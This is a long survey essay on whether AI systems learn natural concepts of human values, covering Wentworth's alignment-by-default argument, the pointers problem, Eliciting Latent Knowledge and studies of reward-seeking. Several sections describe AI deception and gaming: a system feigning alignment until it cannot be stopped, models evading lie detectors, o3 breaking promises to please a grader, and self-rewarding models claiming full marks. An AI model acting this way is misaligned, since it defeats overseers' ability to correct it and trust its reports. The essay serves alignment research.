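Several readers found the distinction between natural and convergent concepts unclear. One argued that practically every learner faces the pressures that matter most, which are to predict well and to use little time and memory, so even systems with different senses should share many concepts. Another replied that whether things form a group depends on how a learner measures similarity. For example, two colours can be close together in their amounts of red, green and blue but far apart in hue, saturation and lightness. Supporters of natural abstractions try to avoid this problem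 with information theory, which does not depend on the choice of coordinates, but nobody has yet shown that it identifies the concepts real learners use.

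## The argument that human values are among the learned concepts

A tree or an attacked queen is fairly easy to observe. What a person wants is not, so different learners could all arrive at a concept of trees without arriving at a concept of human values. Wentworth thought in August 2020 that they would probably acquire both. The argument in *Alignment By Default* has roughly six parts:

1. Any model that predicts the world well enough contains human values somewhere, because it has to predict people.
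2. This is not enough for value pointing, because someone who wants to make the values a target still has to say where in the model they are.
3. The same is true of trees, yet many neural networks have a simple embedding of "tree".
4. The likely reason is that "tree" is a natural abstraction, a compact summary of whatever about a tree matters far away. Systems with limited computing power need such summaries to predict distant things.
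5. "Human" is a natural abstraction too, and values are part of the information it summarises.
6. So a broad class of systems trained to predict will probably end up with a simple embedding of human values.

The fifth part is the most doubtful. Values seem a poor candidate for a natural concept, since evolution put them together from whatever rules of thumb helped our ancestors reproduce. Wentworth answers that evolution put trees together just as haphazardly. A tree's inner workings are messy, but most of the details don't affect distant things, and the concept "tree" summarises the ones that do. The information in that concept divides roughly into components, such as the tree's branching pattern. Wentworth expects the concept of a human to divide similarly, with values as one component.

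A photograph shows how a tree branches, but a person's values can be inferred only from what the person says and does, which also depends on their beliefs and mistakes. Someone who carries an umbrella on a dry day may like umbrellas or may wrongly expect rain.

The evidence for the third part concerned things like trees, because the essay appeared seven months before the CLIP findings and fifteen months before those on AlphaZero. Wentworth described the networks as trained for predictive power, without supervision. The church-drawing network fits that description reasonably well, but many of the best-known readable neurons came from classifiers trained on human labels.

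### The probabilities

Wentworth gave the conclusion about a 70% chance of being true. Wentworth was most unsure how to think about properties of natural abstractions, such as branching patterns or values, and also thought natural abstraction might be the wrong framework. Even then, Wentworth saw a reasonable chance of a simple embedding, because networks have simple embeddings of many other complicated things.

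If a predictive model does contain such an embedding, a second system trained on rough data about what people want might adopt it. Wentworth put the chance of this at 10–20%. Multiplying the two figures gives

0.70 × 0.10 = 0.07 and 0.70 × 0.20 = 0.14,

which agrees with the essay's overall figure of about 10% in the short term. For the long term Wentworth guessed about half that, because the first aligned system would then have to help align its successors.

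These figures limit how much the findings about concepts could contribute. Someone who became certain that networks have a simple embedding of values would replace 0.70 with 1. This would multiply the total by about 1.4, raising it to only 10–20%, because the remaining doubt is about training.

Wentworth also called it reasonably plausible that researchers could find the embedding by inspecting the model, but gave this route no separate probability.

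### How CLIP and AlphaZero joined the argument

In March 2021, someone who shared the CLIP results on the Alignment Forum, a website for alignment research, wrote that the results felt "scarily close" to a network that understands abstract concepts, and so to AI with general human-level abilities. The post did not mention values.

A more hopeful interpretation came in December 2021, in a long essay on the natural abstraction hypothesis supervised by another alignment researcher. It concluded that CLIP supports at least a weak form of the hypothesis, because the network's highest layers organise images as what OpenAI called a "loose semantic collection of ideas", which seemed close to how people group things. But the essay did not assume Wentworth's claim about values, and its author was sceptical that alignment by default would work.

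CLIP's finance neuron shows how loose these learned concepts can be. It responds to both piggy banks and the string "$$$", and OpenAI's researchers got the model to classify a dog as a piggy bank by making this neuron fire. People readily associate money with piggy banks, but that association is a poor definition of either.

A year later, Mini (2022), in *[ASoT] Natural abstractions and AlphaZero*, noted that AlphaZero had learned fairly interpretable chess concepts without any human data, and saw interesting implications for the hypothesis. Mini added in a footnote that this was not very surprising, since chess is "somewhat of a toy example", but that the experiments still provided some evidence. AI Impacts, a project that collects evidence about the future of AI, listed the AlphaZero paper and *Zoom In* on a short page about whether networks learn concepts that people could understand,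 which it described as an open question.

These writers used the Spider-Man neuron in CLIP and the king-safety concept in AlphaZero as evidence that networks learn human concepts, or that different learners converge on them. None inferred from these findings that a network would have a concept of human values. That step still depended on Wentworth's comparison with trees. Language models, which learn to predict text about nearly everything, are closer to the kind of system the comparison concerns than CLIP, which learned to match images with captions, or AlphaZero, which learned to win games.

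### Values and the things people value

In replies to reviews of *Alignment By Default*, Wentworth was fairly confident that the inputs to human values, meaning the things people care about, are natural abstractions, but much less confident that the values themselves are. Wentworth reported that practically everyone who discussed the essay had missed this distinction.

A vegetarian and a butcher can have the same concept of a cow. If networks reliably learn "cow", "pain" and "promise", they have the concepts people use to state their values, but those concepts don't determine what anyone thinks about killing cows or breaking promises.

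In a comment on the December 2021 essay, Wentworth said that the 70% had been for the claim about inputs, together with the natural abstraction hypothesis, and that it should now be at least 85%. The original essay is less careful, since it attaches the 70% to a simple embedding of human values. On the narrower reading, the calculation needs another factor, *q*, for the chance that the values are easy to find if their inputs are:

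overall chance = 0.85 × *q* × (0.10 to 0.20)

If *q* is one half, the overall chance is between about 4% and 9%. To keep it at 10%, *q* would have to be at least 59%, even with the higher figure for training. Findings about trees and airplanes better support the narrower claim, but that claim is weaker evidence for value pointing.

Values might still be easy to pick out if they are a fairly short combination of concepts that the model already has. One reviewer of the essay gave the example of someone who doesn't speak your language pointing to two power outlets in turn. You will assume that they mean power outlets, rather than places where one shouldn't put a screwdriver, because "power outlet" is the concept that comes to mind first. A system with the right concepts might need equally few examples.

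Another reviewer thought this reasoning could be made rigorous as a claim about how many labels a learner needs. Suppose a model has a million concepts. Since 2²⁰ is about a million, 20 yes-or-no answers are enough to single out any one of them. A target that combines 50 of the concepts takes up to 50 × 20 = 1,000 answers, plus some more to settle how they fit together. Describing the same target in terms of pixels would take far more. Wentworth agreed, and added that the argument doesn't require people to have tidy, consistent preferences. Whatever they do have only needs to be easy to describe once the model knows the inputs. Nobody knows whether it is, since values might combine 50 concepts or 50,000.

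### The pointers problem

Three months after *Alignment By Default*, Wentworth described a difficulty with the inputs themselves. *The Pointers Problem* starts from the fact that people infer most of what they care about. Light reaches a person's eyes, and the person concludes that there is a tree. Statisticians call such inferred quantities latent variables. Wentworth models a person as an ideal reasoner who chooses the action *a* that maximises

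*E*[*u*(*X*) | *a*],

where *X* stands for the latent variables in the person's own model of the world, *u* for how good the person considers them, and *E* for the average over what the person thinks might be true. The person can act only on this estimate, but wants *u*(*X*) itself to be high.

The essay's main example is an AI system that learns what people want by asking them to rank possible worlds shown in pictures. Suppose a world is worth 100 points without a genocide and 0 with one, and that better roads add 1 point. A person who sees no sign of a genocide thinks there is a 1% chance that one is happening out of sight.

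| World | What the pictures show | Actual value | Value the person estimates |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No genocide | Nothing unusual | 100 | 99 |
| Genocide in the news | Mass graves | 0 | 0 |
| Hidden genocide, better roads | Good roads | 1 | 100 |

The person ranks the hidden genocide first. A system that learned from such rankings would conclude that people mind genocides only when they hear about them. Asking people to rank the system's possible actions doesn't solve the problem either, because they can't foresee all the consequences. They may not even have the concepts for some actions, just as a medieval farmer had none for genetic engineering.

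Watching what people do has a different limitation. Let *N* be the happiness of the people someone can affect and *S* the happiness of strangers whom nothing they do will ever reach, and suppose that *u* = *mN* + *kS*. When the person compares two actions, *S* is the same for both, so the difference in expected value is

*m*(*E*[*N* | first action] − *E*[*N* | second action]).

The number *k* has dropped out, so someone who cares deeply about those strangers will make the same choices as someone who doesn't care at all, and we can't distinguish them by observing their behaviour. This is also a problem for the comparison with trees, because a natural abstraction keeps only the information that affects distant things, and *k* affects nothing through the person's choices. A system could learn *k* only from what people say about strangers.

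The philosopher Paul de Font-Reaulx, in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, calls this gap the value generalization problem, since people care about much more than their actions can show. The paper is more optimistic than Wentworth's essay. It argues that human values have a structure that may let an AI system predict a person's other values from a limited sample. For example, someone who helps a neighbour for the neighbour's own sake probably also wants distant strangers to be happy. That inference is sensible for most people but wrong for anyone who cares only about their neighbours.

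Even with perfect information about *u*, a system would have to decide what *X* refers to. If it uses the person's model of the world, it inherits the person's errors, but its own model may contain nothing that corresponds to what the person cares about. Suppose a doctor in 1500 wanted a patient's four humours to be in balance. Humours don't exist, so a helpful system would have to decide whether to aim for good health instead, and it couldn't settle that from the doctor's values alone.

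Wentworth thinks that some concepts clearly refer to something. Trees follow a pattern that recurs in many places, and even an alien could notice that examining one tree gives information about others. A commenter on the essay proposed testing whether a word refers to something by putting two people in separate but identical rooms, asking each to point to what the word names, and seeing whether they choose the same thing. "Tree" would pass, but it is harder to say what the two people should point to for "fairness".

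### Whether learned values would be close enough

Yudkowsky has argued that human values are fragile, meaning that leaving out one component could ruin the result. A system that had every human value except a dislike of boredom might fill the future with repetitions of a single perfect moment. If he is right, a learned concept of values would have to be almost exactly correct.

Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, objected that learned models don't usually leave out an essential feature. A face without a nose looks badly wrong, but systems that generate faces almost never omit the nose. A child drawing from memory might forget it, just as someone writing down human values from memory might forget boredom. A system that learns from a great many examples makes smaller errors, spread over many features, and more data makes them smaller still. Grace also could not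 think of a slight difference in values that might survive extensive training and would clearly be catastrophic.

This is a good reply to the argument about missing components, but people are much worse at recognising good futures than faces. They recognise faces almost perfectly, so they can tell at once when a generated one is wrong. The example of the hidden genocide shows that they can misjudge futures, and the data for learning values would contain their mistakes.

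It also matters which way a small error points. In a discussion of fragility, Wentworth sketched a toy model of this. Near the best possible world, whose value is *u*\*, a small change has a cost that depends on its direction:

*u* ≈ *u*\* − ½(λ₁δ₁² + λ₂δ₂²)

Here δ₁ and δ₂ are the sizes of the change in two directions, and λ₁ and λ₂ measure how much people care about each. Suppose *u*\* is 1, λ₁ is 200 and λ₂ is 0.2. A change of 0.1 in the second direction lowers the value to 0.999, while the same change in the first lowers it to zero. "Close to human values" therefore means little without a measure of closeness, and two things that are close together in a network's representation may be far apart to a person.

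### Disagreement between people and cultures

Wentworth considers cultural differences the main reason to doubt that values are a natural abstraction. Cultures disagree far more about the treatment of animals or the authority of parents than about which things are trees.

The December 2021 essay replies that people need shared concepts in order to disagree at all. Two societies may differ over why liberty matters, or how much of it to give up for security, but both know what the argument is about. This supports convergence on "liberty" as an input, but not on how much liberty is worth. The essay admits that the evidence is weak even for the input, because cultures have influenced one another and all human minds are very similar.

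Grace argues that disagreement about values makes the problem easier in one respect. If people would still have somewhat different values after thinking carefully, human values are a region rather than a point. Even one person might reach different values after different periods of reflection. An AI system would then not need to match anyone's values exactly, because putting a system with values anywhere in the region in charge of the future would be no worse, on average, than putting another person in charge.

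But a region is harder to find inside a network than a point. A language model predicts text by many different people, so it benefits from working out what the current writer wants. It is less clear what the model would gain from a separate concept of what humanity wants. Researchers who looked for "human values" might find only a general ability to model the current writer's values, and would still have to choose which writer's values to use.

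### What researchers would be looking for

Wentworth worried that nobody could recognise the embedding even if it were in plain view, because nobody knows its "type signature", the programmer's term for the kind of input a function takes and the kind of output it gives. The bishop-pair function takes a chess position and gives 0 or 1. A function for human values might take a possible future and give a number, or take two futures and rank them. It might also need a particular person as input, or human values might not be a single function at all.

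A probe needs examples with correct answers, and a researcher must decide what form the answers take before writing them. McGrath and colleagues could look for the concept of a threat in AlphaZero because Stockfish's programmers had already made that decision.

A network could also make excellent judgements about values without having any tidy concept of them. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (2025) compares small networks that produce exactly the same picture of a skull. One came from Picbreeder, an open-ended search, and another from the standard training method. The networks trained in the standard way had disorganised internals, which the paper calls a "fractured entangled representation", while those from the open-ended search largely did not. These networks are tiny, and the paper says only that large models may have the same problem. Still, the result is a direct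 counterexample to the idea that a good output guarantees a simple embedding. A language model that answers moral questions well could likewise lack a simple embedding of values.

### What people say about values

A model that learns from text will almost certainly acquire some concept that goes with the phrase "human values". One reviewer of *Alignment By Default* pointed out that this doesn't require the natural abstraction hypothesis, because people use the phrase and the model has to predict their words. Researchers could give the model the phrase and see which neurons respond, although the reviewer doubted this would work.

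The reviewer's main objection was that the resulting concept would be a bad target. People use the phrase "human values" in contradictory ways, and often to impress one another. A system that maximised "human values" as the average YouTube video uses the phrase would probably produce a lot of displays of virtue and loyalty, and do little to make the world better. The alternative is what an ideal philosopher would mean by the phrase after very long reflection, but the reviewer did not expect to recognise that concept even after seeing ten examples. It therefore fails Wentworth's test of whether people can pick up a concept from a few examples.

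People learn many ordinary evaluative words without definitions, as a child learns what counts as unkind or unfair. This is the best reason to think that some value concepts are natural, but kindness is only one part of what anyone values.

The concept of human values is easy to confuse with the concept of what people say about values, because the two agree in most of the data. Where they differ, the second often predicts the data better, since the data consists of what people say. The December 2021 essay gives this as an important reason to expect Wentworth's plan to fail. A system that can learn the concept of human values could also learn the other concept, and human feedback would favour the other one. The same difficulty arose with the strawberry and the button, but there people could at least check the pedestal.

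A second reviewer asked whether "Molochian" values might also be a natural abstraction. The word comes from a popular essay about competition that leaves everyone worse off, as when firms cut safety standards because their rivals have. For a learner that observed what societies do, the results of such competition might be easier to summarise than what people in those societies want.

### The learned concepts nearest to values

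CLIP's neurons for emotions and social judgements are a better test of these worries than its neurons for objects. Goh and colleagues labelled one of them "mental illness". It responds to words such as "depression", "anxiety" and "therapy", to insults such as "psycho", and more weakly to drugs and sad faces. CLIP combines it with other neurons to separate healthy from unhealthy versions of an emotion, which is close to a judgement about how well someone's life is going.

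The pictures that give the "mental illness" neuron its most negative values show exercise, sports and music events. Depressed people go to concerts too, so the neuron seems to track what people post alongside talk of mental illness and what they post when life looks good. Another neuron mostly responds to jails and helps to represent "persecuted", although many people are imprisoned or persecuted but not both. These associations are sensible for matching images to captions, but a system that tried to make people happy by lowering the "mental illness" neuron's activation would have a badly flawed target.

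Another neuron, which the researchers called "toxic", responds to hate speech and to sexual content. These have little in common morally, but many websites restrict both, which might explain why one neuron covers them. If so, the network has learned something about what people treat as unacceptable online, and someone who used the neuron to represent the concept of harm would penalise a nude painting and miss a politely worded threat.

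Goh and colleagues also suggest that the toxic neuron might help CLIP to match a hateful image with a caption that refutes it. A neuron for hatred can help match captions that express hatred or oppose it, because recognising hatred does not involve a preference against it. All these neurons learned from the same captions that gave CLIP its stereotypes about religion and ethnicity, so a concept of who seems trustworthy or dangerous would probably contain those stereotypes too.

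Newer work on language models has not removed these difficulties. Singh, De Clercq and Lefever (2026) write in *Lost in Activations* that it is still unclear how individual neurons encode even emotions across languages. If researchers cannot yet say whether a model has one concept of sadness across languages, they are a long way from finding a concept of human values that holds across cultures.

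## From having a concept to pursuing it

Even if researchers found that a network had a good concept of what people want, something would still have to make the system use that concept to choose its actions. Wentworth has proposed two ways this could happen. Ordinary training on human feedback might lead the system to adopt the concept by itself, or people might connect the concept directly to whatever chooses the system's actions.

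### Training a system to adopt a concept it already has

Any data about what people want is only a proxy for it. Ratings depend on what the raters noticed, and purchases include things people later regretted. A system that optimises a proxy hard will tend to exploit the difference between the proxy and what people want. *Alignment By Default* suggests that bad data might help. If the ratings are noisy enough, they fit human values about as well as they fit the process that produced them. A system with access to a model that already has a simple embedding of values could then score well just by using that embedding, and might never work out how the rating process differs from those values.

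Whether training makes a system pursue a concept it has learned depends on the kind of mistakes in the data. Suppose raters label 10,000 answers as good or bad, and on 500 of them they all make the same mistake, calling wrong answers good because they are confidently worded and too technical to check. A system that judges whether answers are really good will agree with 9,500 of the labels, while one that predicts what the raters will say can agree with all 10,000. Training rewards agreement with the labels, so it favours a model of the raters over a model of values.

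The model of values might still win if it is much simpler. Imagine a learner that prefers the shortest total description, counting the bits needed to specify a concept and the bits needed to record the labels given that concept. Pointing to one of a million concepts takes about 20 bits. Suppose "good for people" is one of them, and describing the raters' habits takes 1,000 bits more. If the raters make no other mistakes, the values concept leaves

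−0.05 log₂ 0.05 − 0.95 log₂ 0.95 ≈ 0.286

bits unexplained for each label, while the model of the raters leaves none. The extra 1,000 bits pay for themselves after 1,000 / 0.286 ≈ 3,500 labels, and from then on the learner does better by modelling the raters. Random mistakes delay the switch, because they make the systematic ones harder to see:

| Labels also flipped at random | Labels needed to single out the values concept | Labels after which modelling the raters is better |
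| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 28 | 3,500 |
| 20% | 90 | 18,000 |
| 40% | 850 | 180,000 |

The middle column assumes that half the labels are "good", so a learner with no concept at all needs one bit for each.

Wentworth calls the range between the two columns a window, where the data are good enough to reveal values but too poor to reveal the rating process. The window is wide here only because the raters' habits take a lot of information to describe. A language model is trained on a great deal of text about how people misjudge things, so "what a rater would approve of" may be as easy to point to as "good for people". If so, describing the raters' habits would take almost no extra information, and there would be no window. Collecting more ratings of the same kind would not help, since it only makes those habits easier to learn.

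Wentworth accepts that the window may not exist, and expects most of the objectives people use in practice to be so poor that even a little data separates them from human values. The remaining hope is for developers to try many objectives and keep the systems that seem to do what people want. But this selects for systems that seem to work, and the developers are now in the same position as the raters. Wentworth expects this to be the main way the plan would fail, even if no system set out to deceive anyone.

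A system that pursued a basically correct model of human values would be unusually valuable, because it could help design its successor without making the model's errors worse. A system that only looked aligned would design a successor that was better at looking aligned, and nobody would know for certain which kind of system they had.

### Writing the concept into the system's search

Wentworth's *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* (2022) proposes a more direct method, "Just Retarget the Search". It assumes that the natural abstraction hypothesis is roughly right and that capable systems develop a general-purpose internal search, a process that takes a goal and looks for ways to achieve it. People would find this search and the system's concept of the intended target, then rewire the search to aim at that concept.

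AlphaZero is a convenient example because its programmers built its search separately from its network. The search looks for moves that lead to positions the network rates as winning. Someone could replace that rating with the output of a probe for king safety, and the search would then look for moves that lead to safe kings. But the network also suggests which moves to explore, and it would still suggest moves that are good for winning. The search would also reach positions unlike those in the human games that McGrath and colleagues used to fit their probes.

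Nobody writes a search like this into a language model, so people would have to find one inside it. If they could, they would avoid inner misalignment, in which training gives a system a different goal from the one it rewards, but they would still have to choose the right target. Wentworth thought they would probably have to write the target as a combination of the system's concepts, and guessed that "user intention" would be easier to express this way than "human values". They might also have to repeat the rewiring throughout training, starting when the search was only partly formed. Wentworth didn't consider the method robust enough for a superintelligent system, where a slightly wrong target could be disastrous.

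The main objection is that there may be no separate search to retarget. A system that can do 10¹⁵ calculations can't compare 10¹⁰⁰ plans. It might compare ten, or a million, so most of the skill would lie in generating them. Changing how it chooses among them would only select the best of the plans it had generated for its old goal. One critic also asked why training would keep a general search at all, when a system with one fixed goal could use shortcuts suited to it.

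Wentworth replied that many shortcuts depend on the environment rather than the goal. In a maze, for example, it helps to try the paths that reduce the straight-line distance to the exit. The same method works for any other destination in the maze.

Chess programs contain shortcuts of both kinds. Another critic imagined giving Stockfish a goal about its number of pawns instead of winning. Its method of looking ahead would still work, but its rules for judging who is winning would be useless, and someone would have to recalculate its tables of solved endgames. A retargeted system might therefore be much less capable than similar systems that kept their original goals. How much this matters depends on how closely the systems compete. A defender of the proposal thought developers with such good tools could retarget all the relevant systems, which would then pursue human values inefficiently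 but well enough.

Wentworth also pointed to people, who can take on almost any task. A colleague's job had included finding housing for 13 people at two days' notice, dealing with neighbours' complaints about a party and shipping books abroad in time for Christmas. This suggests that people have a search process they can aim at different goals, though Wentworth conceded that they seldom use it and mostly rely on habit.

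A system may search for facts as well as actions. If someone changed the goal of its search for a friend's location from truth to human happiness, the system would believe whatever was pleasant. Wentworth would change only the outermost search, which sets tasks for the others, but people would have to be able to identify it.

### A system that understands the goal but does not share it

A comment on *Alignment By Default* uses paperclips to explain the argument from deception. Suppose an accident of design and a few mislabelled examples have left a very capable system with a goal best satisfied by a world full of paperclips. The system knows that its makers did not intend this. But it compares plans by the number of paperclips it expects each to produce, and its makers' intentions affect that number only through what the makers will do.

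If a system's goal is to make paperclips and its makers can still shut it down, its best plan may be to behave exactly as they hope. For example, if openly making paperclips has a 1% chance of success and waiting until nobody can interfere has a 50% chance, waiting gives 50 times as many expected paperclips. A better concept of human values would only help such a system work out what would reassure people. One would therefore expect to find an excellent understanding of values both in an aligned system and in one pretending to be aligned.

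One reply is that a model trained only to predict text doesn't have goals of this kind, so it is neither aligned nor misaligned. It acquires goals when developers train it to act, and by then it already has concepts of what people want. It might adopt one of those as its goal before it can hide a different one. This is possible, but if another goal forms first, later training on human feedback may teach the model only how to behave while people are watching.

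Another reply is that developers could inspect the system continuously from the start of training, and restart if they saw the wrong goal forming. They would then not need tools that work on a system actively trying to hide its goals. This would be expensive, and the tools would have to detect a goal while it was still developing.

### A reporter that says what people would believe

*Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (December 2021), by Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu of the Alignment Research Center, addresses the related problem of how to get a system to report what it knows, without requiring it to share anyone's goals. In their example, an AI system guards a diamond in a vault that people watch through a camera. A thief might take the diamond and leave a picture of it in front of the camera. The system might represent the theft internally even though the people watching see nothing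 wrong.

The developers add a reporter, an extra network that reads the system's internal state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond in the vault?" They train it on cases where they are sure of the answer. A reporter that translates the system's knowledge will do well on these, but so will one that works out what a person watching the video would believe:

| Case | Translating reporter | Person-simulating reporter |
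| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing happens | "Yes" | "Yes" |
| A thief visibly takes the diamond | "No" | "No" |
| A thief leaves a picture in its place | "No" | "Yes" |

Only the last case distinguishes the reporters, and people don't know the right answer there. If they included it in the training data by mistake, they would label it "Yes" and reward the wrong reporter. A probe for "good for people" has the same problem, since people have to supply its labels.

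Christiano, Cotra and Xu wanted a training method that would work even in the worst case. They considered many methods and looked for a situation where each would fail. For example, developers could penalise complicated reporters, hoping that translation was simpler than simulating a person. But if the system thought about the world very differently from people, translation might be more complicated. They did not find a method that passed every such test.

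The natural abstraction hypothesis offers some hope but doesn't guarantee success in the worst case. If the system has a simple embedding of "diamond", a translating reporter only has to read it off. A person-simulating reporter has to predict what someone would conclude from the video, which sounds harder, but a system that often interacts with people will need to predict their beliefs anyway and may have a simple embedding of those too. Finding readable concepts in a network does not show which embedding a reporter would use.

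### Pushing a learned concept to its maximum

A concept can also fail as a target because it was accurate only on ordinary inputs. For example, when Goh and colleagues added the word "trash" to test images, a classifier built on CLIP changed its answer to "waste container" for 95.4% of them, although the word altered only about 7.6% of the pixels.

This problem differs from the cat and car neuron because a bin and the word "trash" are related. CLIP learned to associate them from captions, where the association is useful. But if someone built a robot that tried to produce whatever CLIP would classify as "waste container", it would write signs, because writing a sign is easier than making a bin. In ordinary photographs, nobody has looked for the easiest way to satisfy the classifier.

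Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured this effect for language models in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (October 2022). Developers often train a reward model to predict which answers people prefer, then train a language model to score well with it. Having people judge the results at every stage would cost too much, so the researchers used a large reward model in their place and called its scores "gold". They trained smaller reward models on its judgements, optimised answers against these proxies, and measured how the gold score changed.

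The proxy's score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell. The researchers measured how far optimisation had moved the model's answers from their original distribution, using *d*, the square root of a standard measure called KL divergence. When they generated *n* answers and kept the one that the proxy liked best, the change in the gold score closely followed

*R* = *d*(*α* − *βd*), where *d*² = ln *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*.

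For reinforcement learning, which adjusts the model itself, the formula was *R* = *d*(*α* − *β* ln *d*). Here *α* describes how much optimisation helps at first, and *β* how quickly the errors in the proxy take over. If *α* is 1 and *β* is 0.2, to take invented values, choosing the best of *n* answers gives:

| Answers to choose from | *d* | Change in gold score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
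| 100 | 1.90 | 1.18 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 1.25 |
| 1,000,000 | 3.58 | 1.02 |
| 1,000,000,000 | 4.44 | 0.50 |

The gold score peaks at about 1,400 answers, and by a billion most of the gain is lost, although the proxy's own score for the chosen answer keeps rising. Larger proxies and those trained on more data gave better results in the experiments. This supports one part of the case for value pointing. If a model's own concept of values were more accurate than a separately trained reward model, developers could optimise against it further before the result got worse. They would still have to know when to stop, and outside an experiment they have no gold score to check.

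The experiment also left out one source of error. The proxies learned from the gold model's own judgements, so the gold score included no equivalent of the technical answers that fooled every rater in the earlier example. Real ratings would add such errors to the ones that Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured.

### Using a model's own features as a reward

Some researchers have begun to use what they find inside a model to train it. In *Features as Rewards* (2026), Prasad, Watts and colleagues used probes to estimate from a model's activations whether its factual claims were true, and rewarded it for correcting doubtful ones. This made Gemma 3 12B 58% less likely to make things up. It is the closest experiment so far to value pointing, since it uses information already in the model as a target. But claims about what is good for people are much harder to check independently than factual claims.

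Chris Cundy and Adam Gleave found that training with such a target can also produce deceptive models. In *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors Can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (2025), they used a lie detector that read a model's activations to help decide which answers to prefer in training. When reinforcement learning let models try out new answers, some learned to get lies past the detector, and more than 85% of their answers were deceptive. The same method produced honest models if the detector caught enough lies, or if a penalty kept the model close to its original behaviour. When models instead learned from a fixed set of answers, deception stayed below 25% with realistic detectors.

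The difference may be partly due to exploration. A model that tries many new answers has more chances to find a false one that the detector misses, and training then makes such answers more common. One precaution is to take the readings from a frozen copy of the model, so that training can't change how the copy represents a lie. The trained model could still learn to write lies that the copy doesn't recognise.

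Zhong (2026), in *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas*, used a simpler signal, a small model's stated rating of its own answers. Qwen3.5-2B gave each of its answers a reward from 0 to 9, with no instructions about what to value. The sixty training runs diverged widely. Some versions claimed to have feelings, one produced strings of hyphenated words, and another learned to announce that its answer deserved full marks. Zhong describes this as a toy project, and a stated rating is not the same as an internal concept. Still, the runs started from the same model and used the same questions in the same order, so whatever sense of quality the model began with did not prevent them from diverging.

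Training can also change a model's features when nobody uses them as a reward. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) examines this with the Price equation, which biologists use to describe how traits spread:

change in a trait's average = selection + transmission

The selection term is positive when answers with more of the trait earn higher rewards. Transmission covers changes in the trait itself as training alters the model. The paper describes three features extracted from the activations of a model learning to solve school mathematics problems. The sign of a feature's initial correlation with reward was associated with the direction in which selection pushed it, but not with the exact size of the change. If cautious wording accompanied correct answers, training would tend to make the model more cautious even though nobody had asked for that. A feature connected with honesty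 could rise or fall in the same way.

### Models that pursue the grader's approval

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, tested whether reinforcement learning teaches a model to pursue the approval of its grader, the automated process that scores its answers. They call this reward-seeking. Whenever the grader rewards what the developers want, a reward-seeking model behaves just like one that pursues its developers' intentions, so reward-seeking is hard to detect. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, gives the example of a model that could cheat on a programming test but reasons that a grader would probably catch it. The model does the right thing, so its answer provides no grounds for correcting it in training.

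The team separated the two possibilities by changing what models believed. They trained two copies of a model on invented documents, such as news articles and manuals. One copy's documents described a grader that preferred one style of code and users who preferred the opposite. The other copy's documents reversed the preferences. The team then compared how often each copy used the style:

grader gap = rate when the grader prefers the style − rate when the users prefer it

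If the model ignored both parties, the gap would be zero. Telling a model only about the grader would not have been enough, because it might have inferred that users wanted the same thing.

They applied the method to versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool, but could finish its task only by breaking the promise. This time the documents set the grader against OpenAI's leadership. The full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), reports how often the model broke its promise:

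| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants the task finished | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version's behaviour depended much more on what it believed the grader rewarded than the early version's did. When it believed the grader rewarded honesty, it broke fewer promises than the early version, so it was not simply less honest. In some of its written reasoning, it recalled that the leadership wanted honesty, concluded that the grader would reward finishing, and broke its promise.

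The researchers also compared, two at a time, how much the grader, users, leadership and an invented European law influenced harmless choices of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks. During training, the gap between two parties grew when one of them was the grader and changed much less otherwise. This makes it unlikely that later versions had simply become better at absorbing the documents. The increase was clear in two of the four main sets of tasks and mixed in the others. To check the method, the researchers trained models to please a known party and tested whether the method could identify that party. It mostly could, but a model trained to please users still appeared to side slightly with the grader on three of the four sets of tasks.

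Højmark and colleagues call the grader, the user and the developer natural abstractions, which any capable model has strong reason to represent. The natural abstraction hypothesis, which gives hope of finding a concept of human values in a model, therefore also predicts a concept of the grader, and training more directly rewards the model for using that one. They also cite Anthropic's findings on Claude Fable 5. Probes showed that the model distinguished training environments that were easier to exploit from those that were harder. When researchers steered the model away from its representation of the grader, its behaviour changed and its reward fell, which shows that it used the concept. Together with the experiments on o3, this is some of the best evidence that a learned concept can come to guide what a model does, although the concept is the grader's approval rather than human values.

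### Why varied training may favour reward-seeking

*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues at Apollo Research, offers a mathematical framework for explaining which traits spread during reinforcement learning. For a fixed amount of computing power, it predicts that more varied training favours strategies that work in many environments, such as seeking reward. *Physics of RL* reaches a similar conclusion from a toy model, in which sufficiently varied training can make reward-seeking dominate even if it is very rare at first.

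Suppose a model trains for 1,000 rounds. If every round is in the same environment, a trick that works there gets as much practice as a general habit of working out what the grader wants. If the rounds are split evenly across 100 environments, each with a different trick, every trick gets only ten rounds, while the general habit can still get all 1,000.

Like reward-seeking, trying to do what people intend is a general habit, so varied training should favour it over narrow tricks. The two would score equally well wherever the grader judged correctly, but reward-seeking would score higher where the grader made a mistake, just as the model of the raters scored higher on the 5% of labels that were wrong. Training in more environments doesn't remove that advantage unless the graders also improve.

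### The debate over alignment by default in 2026

Some of the newest evidence is encouraging. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, December 2026) repeated the reward-seeking experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. Reinforcement learning therefore doesn't always produce reward-seeking, though it is unclear whether the difference from o3 is due to model size, the amount or variety of training, or something else. The o3 versions also had no safety training, so they don't show how a finished product would behave. Developers can reward traits like honesty and fairness directly, and an optimist may hope that a model that already understands those traits will apply them in situations the training didn't cover.

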